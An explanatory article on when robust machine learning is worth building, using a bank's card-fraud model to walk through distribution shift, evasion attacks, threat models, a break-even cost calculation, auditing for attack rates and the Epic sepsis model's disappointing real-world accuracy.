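# When robust machine learning is worth developing for an application

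## What is robust machine learning, and why would anyone do without it?

Robust machine learning means building a model so that it stays accurate when its inputs have shifted away from its training data or when someone is attacking it. A model is a program that makes predictions about new cases using rules that an algorithm derived from many past examples. Such models filter spam, approve loans, read medical scans and help to steer cars. Any of them can lose accuracy when circumstances change, and researchers have developed techniques to limit the loss. These techniques have drawbacks, and many developers leave them out, sometimes for good reasons.

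### A bank's fraud model

A bank that issues payment cards is a convenient example because its model faces both changing customer habits and fraudsters trying to evade it. Each time a customer pays, the bank has a moment to approve or block the payment. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) describes the data used for that decision. Each payment record includes the time and amount, how the terminal read the card, details of the cardholder such as age and country, and the merchant's line of business. These are the model's inputs, or features, usually written x. Banks tend to add features that summarise the card's recent history, because a payment that looks normal on its own may look suspicious if it is the sixth in an hour.

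Every past payment also has a label, y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for a genuine purchase. Human investigators assign the label after consulting the cardholder, so it comes late, by about a week on average in one card dataset that Lucas and Jurgovsky discuss.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to make its predictions match the labels of past payments as closely as possible. The bank then tests the model on labelled payments held out of training, and the share it gets right is its accuracy. Deployment begins when the bank runs the model on new payments, whose labels nobody yet knows. Accuracy can mislead here because fraud is rare. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud, so fraud teams also count false alarms and missed frauds separately.

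The bank can use the test to predict future accuracy only if future payments resemble past ones. Statisticians make the stricter assumption that training and deployment data are independent draws from the same probability distribution, in which case accuracy in the test is a fair forecast of accuracy in use. If the assumption fails, the model keeps making predictions with no outward sign of trouble. According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), fraud specialists mostly notice the problem when the error rate rises, and when labels arrive late, this can be well after the damage began.

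### How payments drift away from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The joint distribution of payments and labels, P(x, y), is the product of two factors that can change independently: P(x), how common each kind of payment is, and P(y|x), how likely a payment of that kind is to be fraudulent.

In covariate shift, or X-shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. Lucas and Jurgovsky give a seasonal example, in which customers' buying habits change over the year but fraudsters' methods do not. In December, people might spend more, later in the evening, at shops they have never used before. A payment with given characteristics is still as likely to be fraudulent as it was in June, so what the model learned about fraud still holds. The model may still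 perform worse, because December brings more of the payments it already classified poorly, or kinds of payment that were rare in the training data.

Concept shift, or Y|X-shift, is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Suppose that small purchases of digital gift cards were nearly always genuine in the training data, but a gang then starts using stolen cards to make them. The input is the same as before, but the right answer has changed. Training on more of last year's data would only reinforce the model's mistake.

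There is also label shift, in which the overall share of fraud changes but fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before. A large theft of card numbers, for example, might raise fraud from one payment in a thousand to five. If a spending pattern is twenty times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones, about 2% of payments with that pattern are fraudulent at the old rate and about 9% at the new one. A model that still puts the risk at 2% will approve too many of them. Label shift therefore normally changes both P(x) and P(y|x), so if shifts are sorted into only two kinds, it falls partly under each.

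Real shifts are mixtures of X-shift and Y|X-shift, and the proportions matter because the remedies differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for dividing a fall in performance between the two. If the mix of inputs has moved only a little, developers can reweight the old data to resemble the new mix. If new kinds of input have appeared, they may have to collect and label examples. A change in P(y|x) is harder to fix. Training for the worst case may help, or a new feature may restore a stable relation between inputs and answers, but sometimes the old data are no longer useful. A bank that orders "a robust model" without knowing which of these problems it faces could easily pay for the wrong remedy.

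### Attacks and threat models

Unlike the seasons, a thief may try to fool the bank's model. In an evasion attack, someone deliberately alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where a change to a few pixels, too slight for a person to notice, can make a model name the wrong object. Formally, the attacker starts from an input x with correct answer y and looks for an altered version x′, within a small distance ε of x, for which the model's answer is no longer y. Alterations in card fraud are cruder. For example, a thief who wants to spend a large sum might split it into several amounts and time them to resemble the cardholder's habits.

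Attackers can also corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) consider evasion the more pressing danger for banks, because outsiders rarely have access to the training data and would have to make an enormous number of payments to influence it.

The line between evasion and concept shift is blurred. A gang that moves to gift cards because they are easy to resell has caused a concept shift, while one that moves there after testing which payments the bank approves has mounted an evasion attack. The two may look identical in the bank's records. If the bank responds with a new model, it may solve the first problem for some time, but the second gang will start testing the new model.

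Whether an attack is plausible depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a standard scale for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and internal design. Few real attackers know this much, and the assumption is mainly useful for testing a model against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, like a thief who knows which features the bank computes but has never seen the model.

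Attackers' capabilities vary just as much. Someone attacking an image classifier may be able to try thousands of altered pictures at almost no cost. A card thief can choose the amount and time of a payment but cannot rewrite the card's history, and every experiment uses up a stolen card that cost something to get. Automatic checks block cards that are used too often. Human investigators may also block a card some time after the model lets a payment through, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, so the thief learns less from an approval than it might seem. A defence designed for the image attacker may be excessive against the card thief, or may guard against the wrong kind of attack.

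### Robust to what?

An input is exposed if it is shifted or attacked, and ordinary otherwise. A robust model keeps its accuracy on exposed inputs. Researchers use "robust" less consistently. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) considers only attacks and counts a model as robust if an outsider cannot reliably make it do what they want. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) uses the word for withstanding both adversaries and rare or extreme events.

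Using "robust" for both resistance to attacks and resistance to natural shift can suggest that the same work provides both, and often it does not. Developers can define the standard attack exactly, as any change to an input smaller than ε, then generate such changes and train against them. Natural shift has no comparable definition, and *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes it as the more abstract of the two notions for this reason. For example, shopping in December differs from shopping in June by more than a small change to each input, so a model trained against small changes has not been trained for the seasonal shift.

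In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared a large collection of the image classifiers then available. They found that robustness to artificial alterations often failed to carry over to shifts that arose naturally between sets of photographs. Larger and more varied training data was the main thing that improved robustness to natural shifts, but it did not always help. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that a classifier trained to cope with one sort of distortion tends to overfit to it and do badly on others.

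Training on varied data does not reliably protect a model from attackers. Several years of payments from many countries will make a fraud-detection model's mistakes rarer, but an attacker can look for the ones that remain. A model that errs on one payment in ten thousand serves ordinary customers well, but a thief who finds out which payment that is can make it repeatedly.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* reports that greater resistance to certain small attacks provably brings greater resistance to random noise, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought that researchers might eventually treat the two problems together. The benefit depends on the application, since random noise regularly affects camera images but hardly matters for a bank's record of amounts and times.

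A more robust model can still be the worse choice. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first is 80% accurate on standard data and 75% on shifted data, while the second is 90% and 76% accurate. The first is more robust in the sense that it loses only 5 points to the shift, compared with 14 for the second. But the second is more accurate on both kinds of data, so a bank that cared only about these figures should choose it, however many of its payments had shifted.

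### Building robustness in, or working around the model

Developers have four main ways to make the model itself more robust. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains it for the worst case over a set of plausible data distributions instead of for the average. Data augmentation adds artificially varied copies of the training examples, such as photographs with blur or simulated fog. Broader data collection adds real examples from more places, periods and users.

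The alternatives leave the model much as it is and change what surrounds it. Retraining replaces an outdated model with one fitted to recent data. An operator can also narrow the operating conditions, which are the places, weather, users or cases in which the system may act. For example, a bank might let its model decide only on domestic payments. A fallback, such as a person, a simple rule or a safe stop, takes over when the model should not be trusted. It needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe detectors of unusual inputs that would set off a fail-safe and call in a human. Finally, barriers outside the model, such as a spending limit or a code sent to the customer's phone, make an attack harder or less profitable whatever the model predicts.

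### Why the answer differs from one application to the next

If robustness had no drawbacks, every model should have it. The least visible drawback is the accuracy penalty, written z, which is how much less accurate a robust model is than a standard one on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues attribute the penalty to the evidence that standard models use, much of which consists of useful but brittle correlations. For instance, frauds might cluster at a particular hour only because one gang happens to work then. A robust model relies less on such correlations, so it benefits less from them while they last.

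For a bank that handles a million ordinary payments a day, a penalty z of a tenth of a percentage point means about a thousand extra mistakes every day, whether or not anyone attacks. Some of those are legitimate payments declined, and others are everyday frauds that the standard model would have caught. Robust training also tends to need more computing, which the bank pays for again each time it retrains the model. It requires staff who know how to attack a model and test a defence, and Raff and colleagues think most companies with a real risk of attack are not equipped for this.

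The harm that robustness prevents varies far more between applications than its cost does. If a change in taste throws off a film recommender, someone may watch a film they don't enjoy. A driverless car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one printed on a shirt. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that an error there can lead directly to a crash. The chance of an attack varies just as much. Outsiders have little to gain from attacking a model that a company uses internally and that never deals with customers, and they have few ways to reach it. Thieves always have a reason to attack the fraud model, because getting past it gives them access to money.

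Experts therefore give different advice. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should avoid robust models and manage the risk in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that safety is hard to add late in a system's design, and that ordinary commercial incentives do little to prepare systems for events outside past experience. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Raff and colleagues are writing about the average company and Hendrycks and colleagues about high-stakes systems. Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable in general, and expect organisations to set their own priorities for each system and use.

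Lunghi and colleagues point out that a bank that underestimates its attackers stays vulnerable to the next effective attack, while one that overestimates them keeps putting up with false alarms and missed frauds for protection it does not need. Both mistakes are expensive, and which is worse depends on how many of the bank's payments are exposed, how much each kind of error costs and how large z is. A break-even condition can combine these quantities.

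## How can one calculate whether robustness pays?

The bank can estimate what each model would cost over its working life and choose the cheaper one. The calculation takes only school algebra, but the inputs are hard to find, especially the share of payments that will be attacked.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the bank will make N predictions before it replaces the model. A share p of the payments are exposed, and 1 − p are ordinary. The standard model is wrong on a fraction s₀ of the exposed payments, and the robust model on a smaller fraction s₁. On ordinary payments, the standard model's error rate is e and the robust model's is e + z, where z is the accuracy penalty. An error costs cₓ on average if the payment was exposed and cₙ if it was ordinary. D is the extra cost of developing the robust model, including staff and computing, so D/N is that cost per prediction.

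The standard model's errors then cost, per prediction,

p·cₓ·s₀ + (1 − p)·cₙ·e

and the robust model costs

p·cₓ·s₁ + (1 − p)·cₙ·(e + z) + D/N

Robustness pays if the second sum is smaller than the first. The term (1 − p)·cₙ·e appears in both and cancels, which leaves

p·cₓ·(s₀ − s₁) > (1 − p)·cₙ·z + D/N

The left side is the saving on exposed payments, and the right side is the cost of the additional errors on ordinary payments plus the development cost. Since e has dropped out, the bank only needs to know how much accuracy it would give up on ordinary payments, not how accurate its present model is on them.

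Solving for p gives the share of exposed payments at which the two models cost the same:

break-even p = (cₙ·z + D/N) ÷ (cₓ·(s₀ − s₁) + cₙ·z)

### The bank's figures

The following values are invented, but they are plausible for a bank worried about evasion attacks.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error on an ordinary payment | cₙ | $5 |
| Cost of an error on an attacked payment | cₓ | $500 |
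| Standard model's error rate on attacks | s₀ | 33% |
| Robust model's error rate on attacks | s₁ | 10% |
| Accuracy penalty | z | 1 percentage point |
| Extra development cost per payment | D/N | $0.05 |

Most errors on ordinary payments are declined purchases, which leave the bank with a phone call to handle and some lost goodwill. An error on an attacked payment costs the bank the stolen money. The 33% figure comes from Raff and colleagues, who cite experiments in which grey-box attackers, with realistic gaps in their knowledge, succeeded at most that often, while white-box attackers succeeded every time.

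If thieves attack one payment in a thousand (p = 0.1%), the robust model saves 0.001 × $500 × 0.23, or 11.5 cents per payment. Its additional errors on ordinary payments cost 5 cents and its development costs another 5, so the bank gains about 1.5 cents per payment. At p = 0.05%, the saving is 5.75 cents and the costs are still about 10, so the bank loses a little over 4 cents per payment. The robust model breaks even at about p = 0.087%, or one attack in 1,150 payments.

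Whether robustness pays also depends on the size of the bank. A $500,000 project costs five cents per payment when the bank spreads it over ten million payments. A bank with a million payments a day would spread the same cost over 365 million payments in a year, or about a seventh of a cent each, and would break even at an attack rate of roughly 0.045%. At an attack rate of 0.05%, the same robust model would therefore be worth buying for the larger bank but not for the smaller one.

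The ratio of the two error costs matters even more. Leaving development aside, the largest accuracy penalty that the bank can tolerate is

z = p/(1 − p) × cₓ/cₙ × (s₀ − s₁)

so a hundredfold increase in the cost ratio allows a penalty a hundred times as large. At p = 0.1% and with equal costs, the bank could afford to lose only 0.023 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, which no known method of robust training is likely to achieve. With cₓ at a hundred times cₙ, it could afford 2.3 points. Including the 5 cents for development reduces this to 1.3 points. If both kinds of error cost $5, the bank could not even recover the development cost, because the robust model would save it only about a tenth of a cent per payment.

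Natural shift may affect a large share of inputs, but an error on a shifted payment tends to cost about the same as any other, because no thief has picked out the most lucrative payments. Suppose that 15% of payments over the model's life are shifted, every error costs $5, and the robust model lowers the error rate on shifted payments from 8% to 5% but raises it by half a percentage point on the rest. Averaged over all payments, the robust model saves 2.25 cents per payment and loses 2.125 cents. The net saving of 0.125 cents per payment would justify a development budget of $12,500 at the small bank and about $456,000 at the large one.

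### Three published models

The condition above generalises several that researchers have published. The oldest of the three discussed here is in the Software Engineering Institute's *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack* (2017). The institute, a defence-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, let users define the "utility" of a model however they liked. Hardening a model has a cost, the utility lost when nobody manipulates the inputs, and a benefit, the utility gained when somebody does. If q is the probability of manipulation, hardening is worthwhile when

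benefit > (1 − q)/q × cost

This is the break-even condition with q = p, a benefit of cₓ·(s₀ − s₁), a cost of cₙ·z, and no development cost. (A line in the middle of the derivation has a plus sign instead of a minus and a π instead of a q, but the final inequality is right.) The multiplier grows quickly as attacks become rarer. The benefit must be 9 times the cost if q is 10%, 99 times if it is 1%, and 999 times if it is 0.1%.

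The Software Engineering Institute also warned that there could be any number of possible manipulations. One can account for this by replacing the left side of the condition with a sum that has a term for each kind of attack or shift, with its own share, cost and reduction in errors. A defence that works against only one kind of attack adds nothing to the terms for the others, and might make some of them negative.

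Raff and colleagues, whose advice to most companies is to avoid robust models, base it partly on a more specific version. They write A for the standard model's accuracy and assume that every attack on that model succeeds, so s₀ = 1. In their formula the robust model errs on attacked inputs exactly as often as on ordinary ones, so s₁ = 1 − A + z. The difference s₀ − s₁ is then A − z, and without development costs the condition becomes

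p·cₓ·(A − z) > (1 − p)·cₙ·z

When the two kinds of error cost the same, the condition simplifies to z < pA. In the paper's example, the standard model is 95% accurate (A) and 1% of predictions are attacks (p), so the accuracy penalty (z) must be below 0.95 percentage points. The robust model must therefore be more than 94.05% accurate.

The equations from Raff and colleagues need correcting before use, as the same errors appear in the 2023 preprint and the 2025 published version. The second equation, which gives the break-even point for unequal costs, is missing a factor of z. In the notation used here, it is printed as p·cₓ·z + cₙ = p·(cₓ·A + cₙ·z), but the second term on the left should be cₙ·z. As printed, equal costs would give pA = 1 instead of pA = z. The third equation, which adds the development cost, subtracts the losses from attacks on the robust model when it should add them. With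 the sign corrected and both error costs equal to c, the break-even point is c = D/(pA − z), which matches the result Raff and colleagues state if D is the cost per prediction.

They also say they assume that all attacks on the robust model fail, which doesn't match their formula. Taken literally, this assumption would make s₁ zero and the limit at equal costs p/(1 − p), so the robust model in the example would need an accuracy of 93.99%. Perhaps they mean that an attack fails if it makes an error no more likely than usual, which would fit the formula. The difference is trivial in the example.

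Two of their other assumptions have much larger effects. Assuming that every attack on the standard model succeeds favours the robust model. With error rates of 33% and 10% instead, the robust model in their example would have to be 94.77% accurate to be worth using. Assuming that an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same favours the standard model, and Raff and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may return the money, voluntarily or under a court order, whereas a fraudster will have moved it out of reach. They accept that the costs could differ by orders of magnitude and that this could make a robust model viable. At a cost ratio of 100, their formula would favour a robust model with an accuracy of only about 47%.

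Nobody should deploy a model like that, but the break-even comparison misses this because it compares two models without checking whether either is worth using. *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that check by assigning a value of zero to ignoring the model and sending every case down the default path, typically to a person. If a correct prediction is worth 1 and an error is worth −k, a model that decides every case is worth α − k·(1 − α), where α is its accuracy. This is positive only if α exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and about 91% when k is 10. A bank should therefore check that the model that comes out ahead in the break-even comparison is also better than having no model.

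Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, assume equal error costs too, but use measured error rates. If the robust model costs no more to run, the operator should leave the classifier undefended as long as the share of attacked inputs is at most

z ÷ (z + s₀ − s₁)

They applied this calculation to published results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In one case, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the undefended model was the better choice unless attackers altered more than about 17% of the images. For another set of defended models, the threshold was about 10%. Samsinger and colleagues thought that real attackers might control as little as 1% of inputs. If so, a rational operator would often leave the model undefended. But this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that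 all errors cost the same. If an error on an attacked image cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary error, the 17% threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

### Working backwards from the threshold

The bank can measure z on held-out payments and estimate s₀ and s₁ by attacking its own models. Its accountants can estimate the costs. The share of attacks, p, is much harder to estimate, because successful attacks look like ordinary purchases and next year's attackers may not have started yet.

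Security analysts have long had this problem with terrorism. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) calculate how likely an otherwise successful hijacking would have to be for each of three security measures to pay for itself. Secondary barriers that protect the cockpit while its door is open would cost $13.5 million a year for all US airliners, and would be worthwhile if the annual probability of an attack exceeded 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. For arming pilots, the threshold is 2%. The air marshal service costs $1.2 billion a year, and would be worthwhile only if there were more than two otherwise successful attacks every year. On these figures, a reader who is confident that the true rate is below two a year can reject the air marshals without estimating it more precisely.

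Similarly, the bank only has to decide whether p is above or below 0.087%. As Stewart and Mueller note, analysts who know the probability can instead solve for the required reduction in risk. If the bank knew that p was 0.1%, it could tell its developers that a robust model with this penalty and budget must cut the error rate on attacks from 33% to 13% or less.

Break-even analysis is common in regulation, where officials often can't quantify what a rule would achieve. The research organisation RAND applied it to a US rule on travel documents at land borders because the available data and methods weren't good enough to estimate the benefits of security regulations. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has argued that agencies should quantify what they can, acknowledge what they can't, and decide using a framework based on break-even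 analysis.

Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, is less convinced, because people who can't estimate a probability may not be able to put reliable bounds on it either. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident tend to discount the danger, and colleagues who share an outlook reinforce each other's confidence. A bank that has never noticed an evasion attack could easily discount the danger in the same way.

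Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the threshold, because a small chance of a much larger harm can justify precautions by itself. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 90% chance that p is 0.03% and a 10% chance that a gang will find a weakness and push it up to 1%. The expected value of p is then 0.127%. Since the saving rises in proportion to p, this is the figure to compare with the break-even value of 0.087%. The robust model therefore pays on average, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

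### Auditing a random sample

The bank can pay to gather some evidence about p. Raff and colleagues recommend that organisations thoroughly check a random sample of predictions, whether or not they fear attacks, because this puts a probabilistic upper bound on p.

The bank can estimate how large a sample it needs with a rule of thumb from medicine. When a drug trial records no cases of a side effect among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n, because if the true frequency were 3/n, a sample of n would contain no cases only about 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, says that regulators require this "rule of 3". To conclude that p is below 0.087%, the bank would have to audit about 3,450 payments and find no attacks.

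That understates how much auditing is needed. If the true share were 0.05%, well below the threshold, a sample of 3,450 payments would still contain at least one attack more than 80% of the time, and the bank could not then rule out a share above the threshold. It would need a sample of about 20,000 payments, which would typically contain ten attacks and put the upper limit at roughly 0.085%.

The auditors will also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of attacks and wrongly label one genuine payment in a thousand as an attack. With a true share of 0.05%, they would report about 0.14%, most of it false alarms, and the bank would buy a robust model that it does not need. Epidemiologists correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains:

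true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of attacks that the auditors recognise, here 0.8, and specificity is the proportion of other payments that they clear, here 0.999. With these values, the formula recovers the true attack rate of 0.05%. But if the bank believed that its auditors wrongly labelled one genuine payment in two thousand, instead of one in a thousand, the formula would give 0.11%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. When attacks are this rare, the bank must know the auditors' false-alarm rate almost exactly to get a reliable result. The estimate also covers only the period audited, and attacks may become more common afterwards.

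### When attackers respond

The derivation used the same p for both models. This is reasonable for natural shift, since the seasons do not depend on which model the bank chose. Attackers, however, may try more or less often after they meet a better defence.

Samsinger and colleagues model attackers as businesses. An attack is worth attempting if its chance of success is greater than

(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) ÷ (reward for success + penalty for failure)

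Suppose a thief gains $400 from a successful attack and spends $60 on each attempt, mainly on stolen card details, with no further penalty for failing. Attacks are profitable if they succeed more than 15% of the time. They succeed 33% of the time against the standard model but only 10% against the robust one, so the thieves give up if the bank uses the robust model. The bank then avoids all its losses from attacks instead of about two-thirds of them, and its break-even share falls from 0.087% to about 0.061%.

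If an attempt cost only $10, attacks would be profitable at any success rate above 2.5%, so thieves would keep attacking either model. They could make up for their lower success rate against the robust model by trying 3.3 times as often, in which case it would save nothing. Samsinger and colleagues expect attacks to cost close to nothing in practice, so that attackers alter as many inputs as they can. This assumption is more convincing for images than for card payments.

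*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) similarly models attackers as weighing the financial cost of altering a record against the gain. It points out that the defender doesn't need a perfect estimate of these costs, because a model that withstands attackers with a given budget also withstands those for whom attacking is more expensive. The bank can therefore err on the safe side by assuming that attacks are cheap, though it may then pay for more protection than it needs.

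### Rare disasters and simultaneous errors

Suppose that an error on an exposed input can kill someone, and that the operator puts the cost of such an error at $10 million. With the bank's other figures unchanged, robustness pays if more than one input in 23 million is exposed. To show by auditing that the share is lower, the operator would have to check about 69 million inputs and find none exposed. By this method, robustness pays even at exposure rates far too low to measure, and the result depends almost entirely on the value chosen for cₓ. That value should include harm to people outside the company, which safety engineers and courts have their own ways of handling.

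Expected cost also doesn't show whether a loss could be ruinous. A 1% chance of losing $500 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $5 million, but only the first could bankrupt a medium-sized bank. Stewart and Mueller defend risk-neutral calculations for governments and large corporations, which can absorb heavy losses, and note that the formula can be adapted for decision-makers who can't. One way is to set cₓ higher than the money lost. Another is to set a maximum probability for a specified disaster and rule out any option that exceeds it, however low its average cost. Farber lists this among the alternatives to break-even analysis.

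Errors that arrive together can also cost more than the same number spread out. Suppose the bank's investigators can handle 100 successful frauds a day at $500 each, and every further fraud costs $1,000 because thieves keep using the card until an investigator gets to it. A thousand frauds at ten a day cost $500,000. If all thousand occur on the day a gang discovers a weakness, they cost $950,000. An average cₓ taken from quiet periods would therefore understate the value of robustness. Bursts also make the audit less reliable, because the rule of 3 assumes that attacks occur independently, and a random sample from three calm months is weak evidence about the fourth.

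Simultaneous errors become more likely when many organisations rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation while its correlated failures leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts. A bank that buys the same fraud model as its competitors would not see this wider harm in its own break-even calculation. Switching suppliers does not fully solve the problem, at least for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models agree with each other more than they agree with the truth, and that the problem is worse among larger models and those from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) finds that even models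 from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts. An operator who adds a second model as a check should therefore measure how often both fail on the same inputs before entering a lower error rate in the calculation.

### Choosing without a probability

Sometimes the bank can defend a range for p but no probabilities within it. Economists call this ambiguity. Manski (2026) describes two rules for it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, the decision-maker picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state of the world is how much worse it turns out than the best option for that state.

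Suppose the bank has audited 2,000 payments and found no attacks. The rule of 3 gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15% for p, which the bank treats as certain for simplicity. Attacks cost the bank money whichever model it uses, so the worst case for both is p = 0.15%. At that rate, the robust model costs about 7.3 cents less per payment, so maximin favours it.

Minimax regret leads to the opposite choice. If the bank keeps the standard model and p turns out to be 0.15%, it will regret the 7.3 cents it could have saved. If it builds the robust model and there are no attacks, it will have wasted 10 cents per payment on development and additional errors. The robust model has the larger possible regret, so the bank should keep the standard one.

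Because costs rise linearly with p, each rule requires comparing only one number with the break-even share of 0.087%. Maximin uses the top of the bank's range, 0.15%, and minimax regret uses the midpoint, 0.075%. The bank would therefore build the robust model under maximin but not under minimax regret. Farber mentions a compromise that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Under that rule, the bank should build the robust model if it gives the worst case a weight of more than about 58%.

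The choice of rule affects how much auditing the bank needs. Under minimax regret, the bank can keep the standard model after a clean audit of about 1,730 payments, half as many as maximin requires. *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography* (2026) considers a related security problem, in which a defender must choose between encryption algorithms without knowing the attacker's budget. It favors minimax regret on the grounds that the resulting strategy stays close to the best one for every plausible budget. The defender may also mix algorithms at random. A bank could likewise send some payments through each model, but it would still pay the whole development cost. With the figures above, the best mixture lowers the maximum regret only from 7.3 cents to 7.1.

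The bank must still judge what is plausible under either rule. Someone can always imagine a worse attack, and under maximin a high enough imagined p would justify robustness whatever the evidence. Minimax regret is less extreme, but the top of the range still has half the influence. Manski insists that the set of possibilities should be credible and come from combining data with plausible theory. If the bank has no data of its own, records of what has happened to similar models in use are the obvious place to start.

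## What has distribution shift cost in real deployments?

Few published cases give a financial cost that can be used directly in the break-even calculation. A hospital may report that a model missed more patients than expected without estimating what those misses cost, and a company may report a loss without saying how much of it came from the model rather than from managers' decisions.

### Measuring the loss

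The cost of a shift is the number of decisions times the increase in the error rate times the cost of an error. The increase depends on which error rate is used for comparison. Suppose the bank's model was wrong on 2% of payments in the test but on 5% of a million payments in use, and each error costs $5. Compared with the test, the shift cost the bank $150,000, but no available model would have stayed at 2%. If the bank could have kept the error rate to 4% by retraining the model every month, it lost $50,000 by not doing so, less the cost of retraining. If its only alternative was hand-written rules that would have been wrong on 6% of payments, the model saved it $50,000.

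### Splitting a fall in accuracy by kind of shift

The bank also needs to know how much of the fall came from X-shift and how much from Y|X-shift. Suppose its customers have moved from shops to the internet, and fraudsters have changed their methods in both places.

| Kind of payment | Share in training data | Share in use | Error rate in training data | Error rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | 80% | 20% | 2% | 3% |
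| Online | 20% | 80% | 6% | 10% |

The overall error rate rises 5.8 points, from 2.8% to 8.6%. To isolate the effect of the fraudsters' new methods, the bank has to hold the mix of payments fixed. The higher error rates add 1.6 points with the old mix and 3.4 points with the new one.

Cai and colleagues use a shared mix that gives the most weight to inputs common in both sets of data. If a kind of payment has share a in the old data and b in the new, its weight is proportional to ab/(a + b). Here both kinds get the same weight, so the shared mix is half shop and half online. The calculation then has three steps:

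- Moving from the old mix to the shared mix, at the old error rates, raises the error rate from 2.8% to 4%. These 1.2 points are X-shift towards payments that the model already found hard.
- Switching to the new error rates, with the mix unchanged, raises it from 4% to 6.5%. These 2.5 points are Y|X-shift.
- Moving from the shared mix to the new one raises it from 6.5% to 8.6%. These 2.1 points are X-shift towards payments that were rare in training.

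Real payments have dozens of features, so the bank can't list every kind of payment in a table. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to guess whether a record comes from the old data or the new, and give the most weight to records that the classifier can't place confidently. The bank needs labelled payments from the new period to do this, but only enough to test a model, which takes fewer than training one.

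In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job, then applied it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Using their method, they attributed 6.3 points of the fall to Y|X-shift and about 2 points to X-shift. They had deliberately left education out of the inputs. Marylanders tend to be better educated, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without training on any Maryland data.

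They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the whole population. This time X-shift accounted for almost all of the fall, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data merely contained too many young people, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The method is limited in medicine because it will find Y|X-shift between two hospitals that define a disease differently, even if their patients are exactly alike.

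### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a hospital software company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

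In 2021, a team at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was only 0.63, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

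The alternative to the model was ordinary care, in which doctors already looked for sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but it raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays. At best, alerts gave doctors useful new information in about one of every 38 stays with an alert. The model was worth having only if the benefit of one timely warning outweighed the burden of 37 unhelpful ones. That might have been true for a disease as deadly as sepsis, provided that doctors kept reading the alerts.

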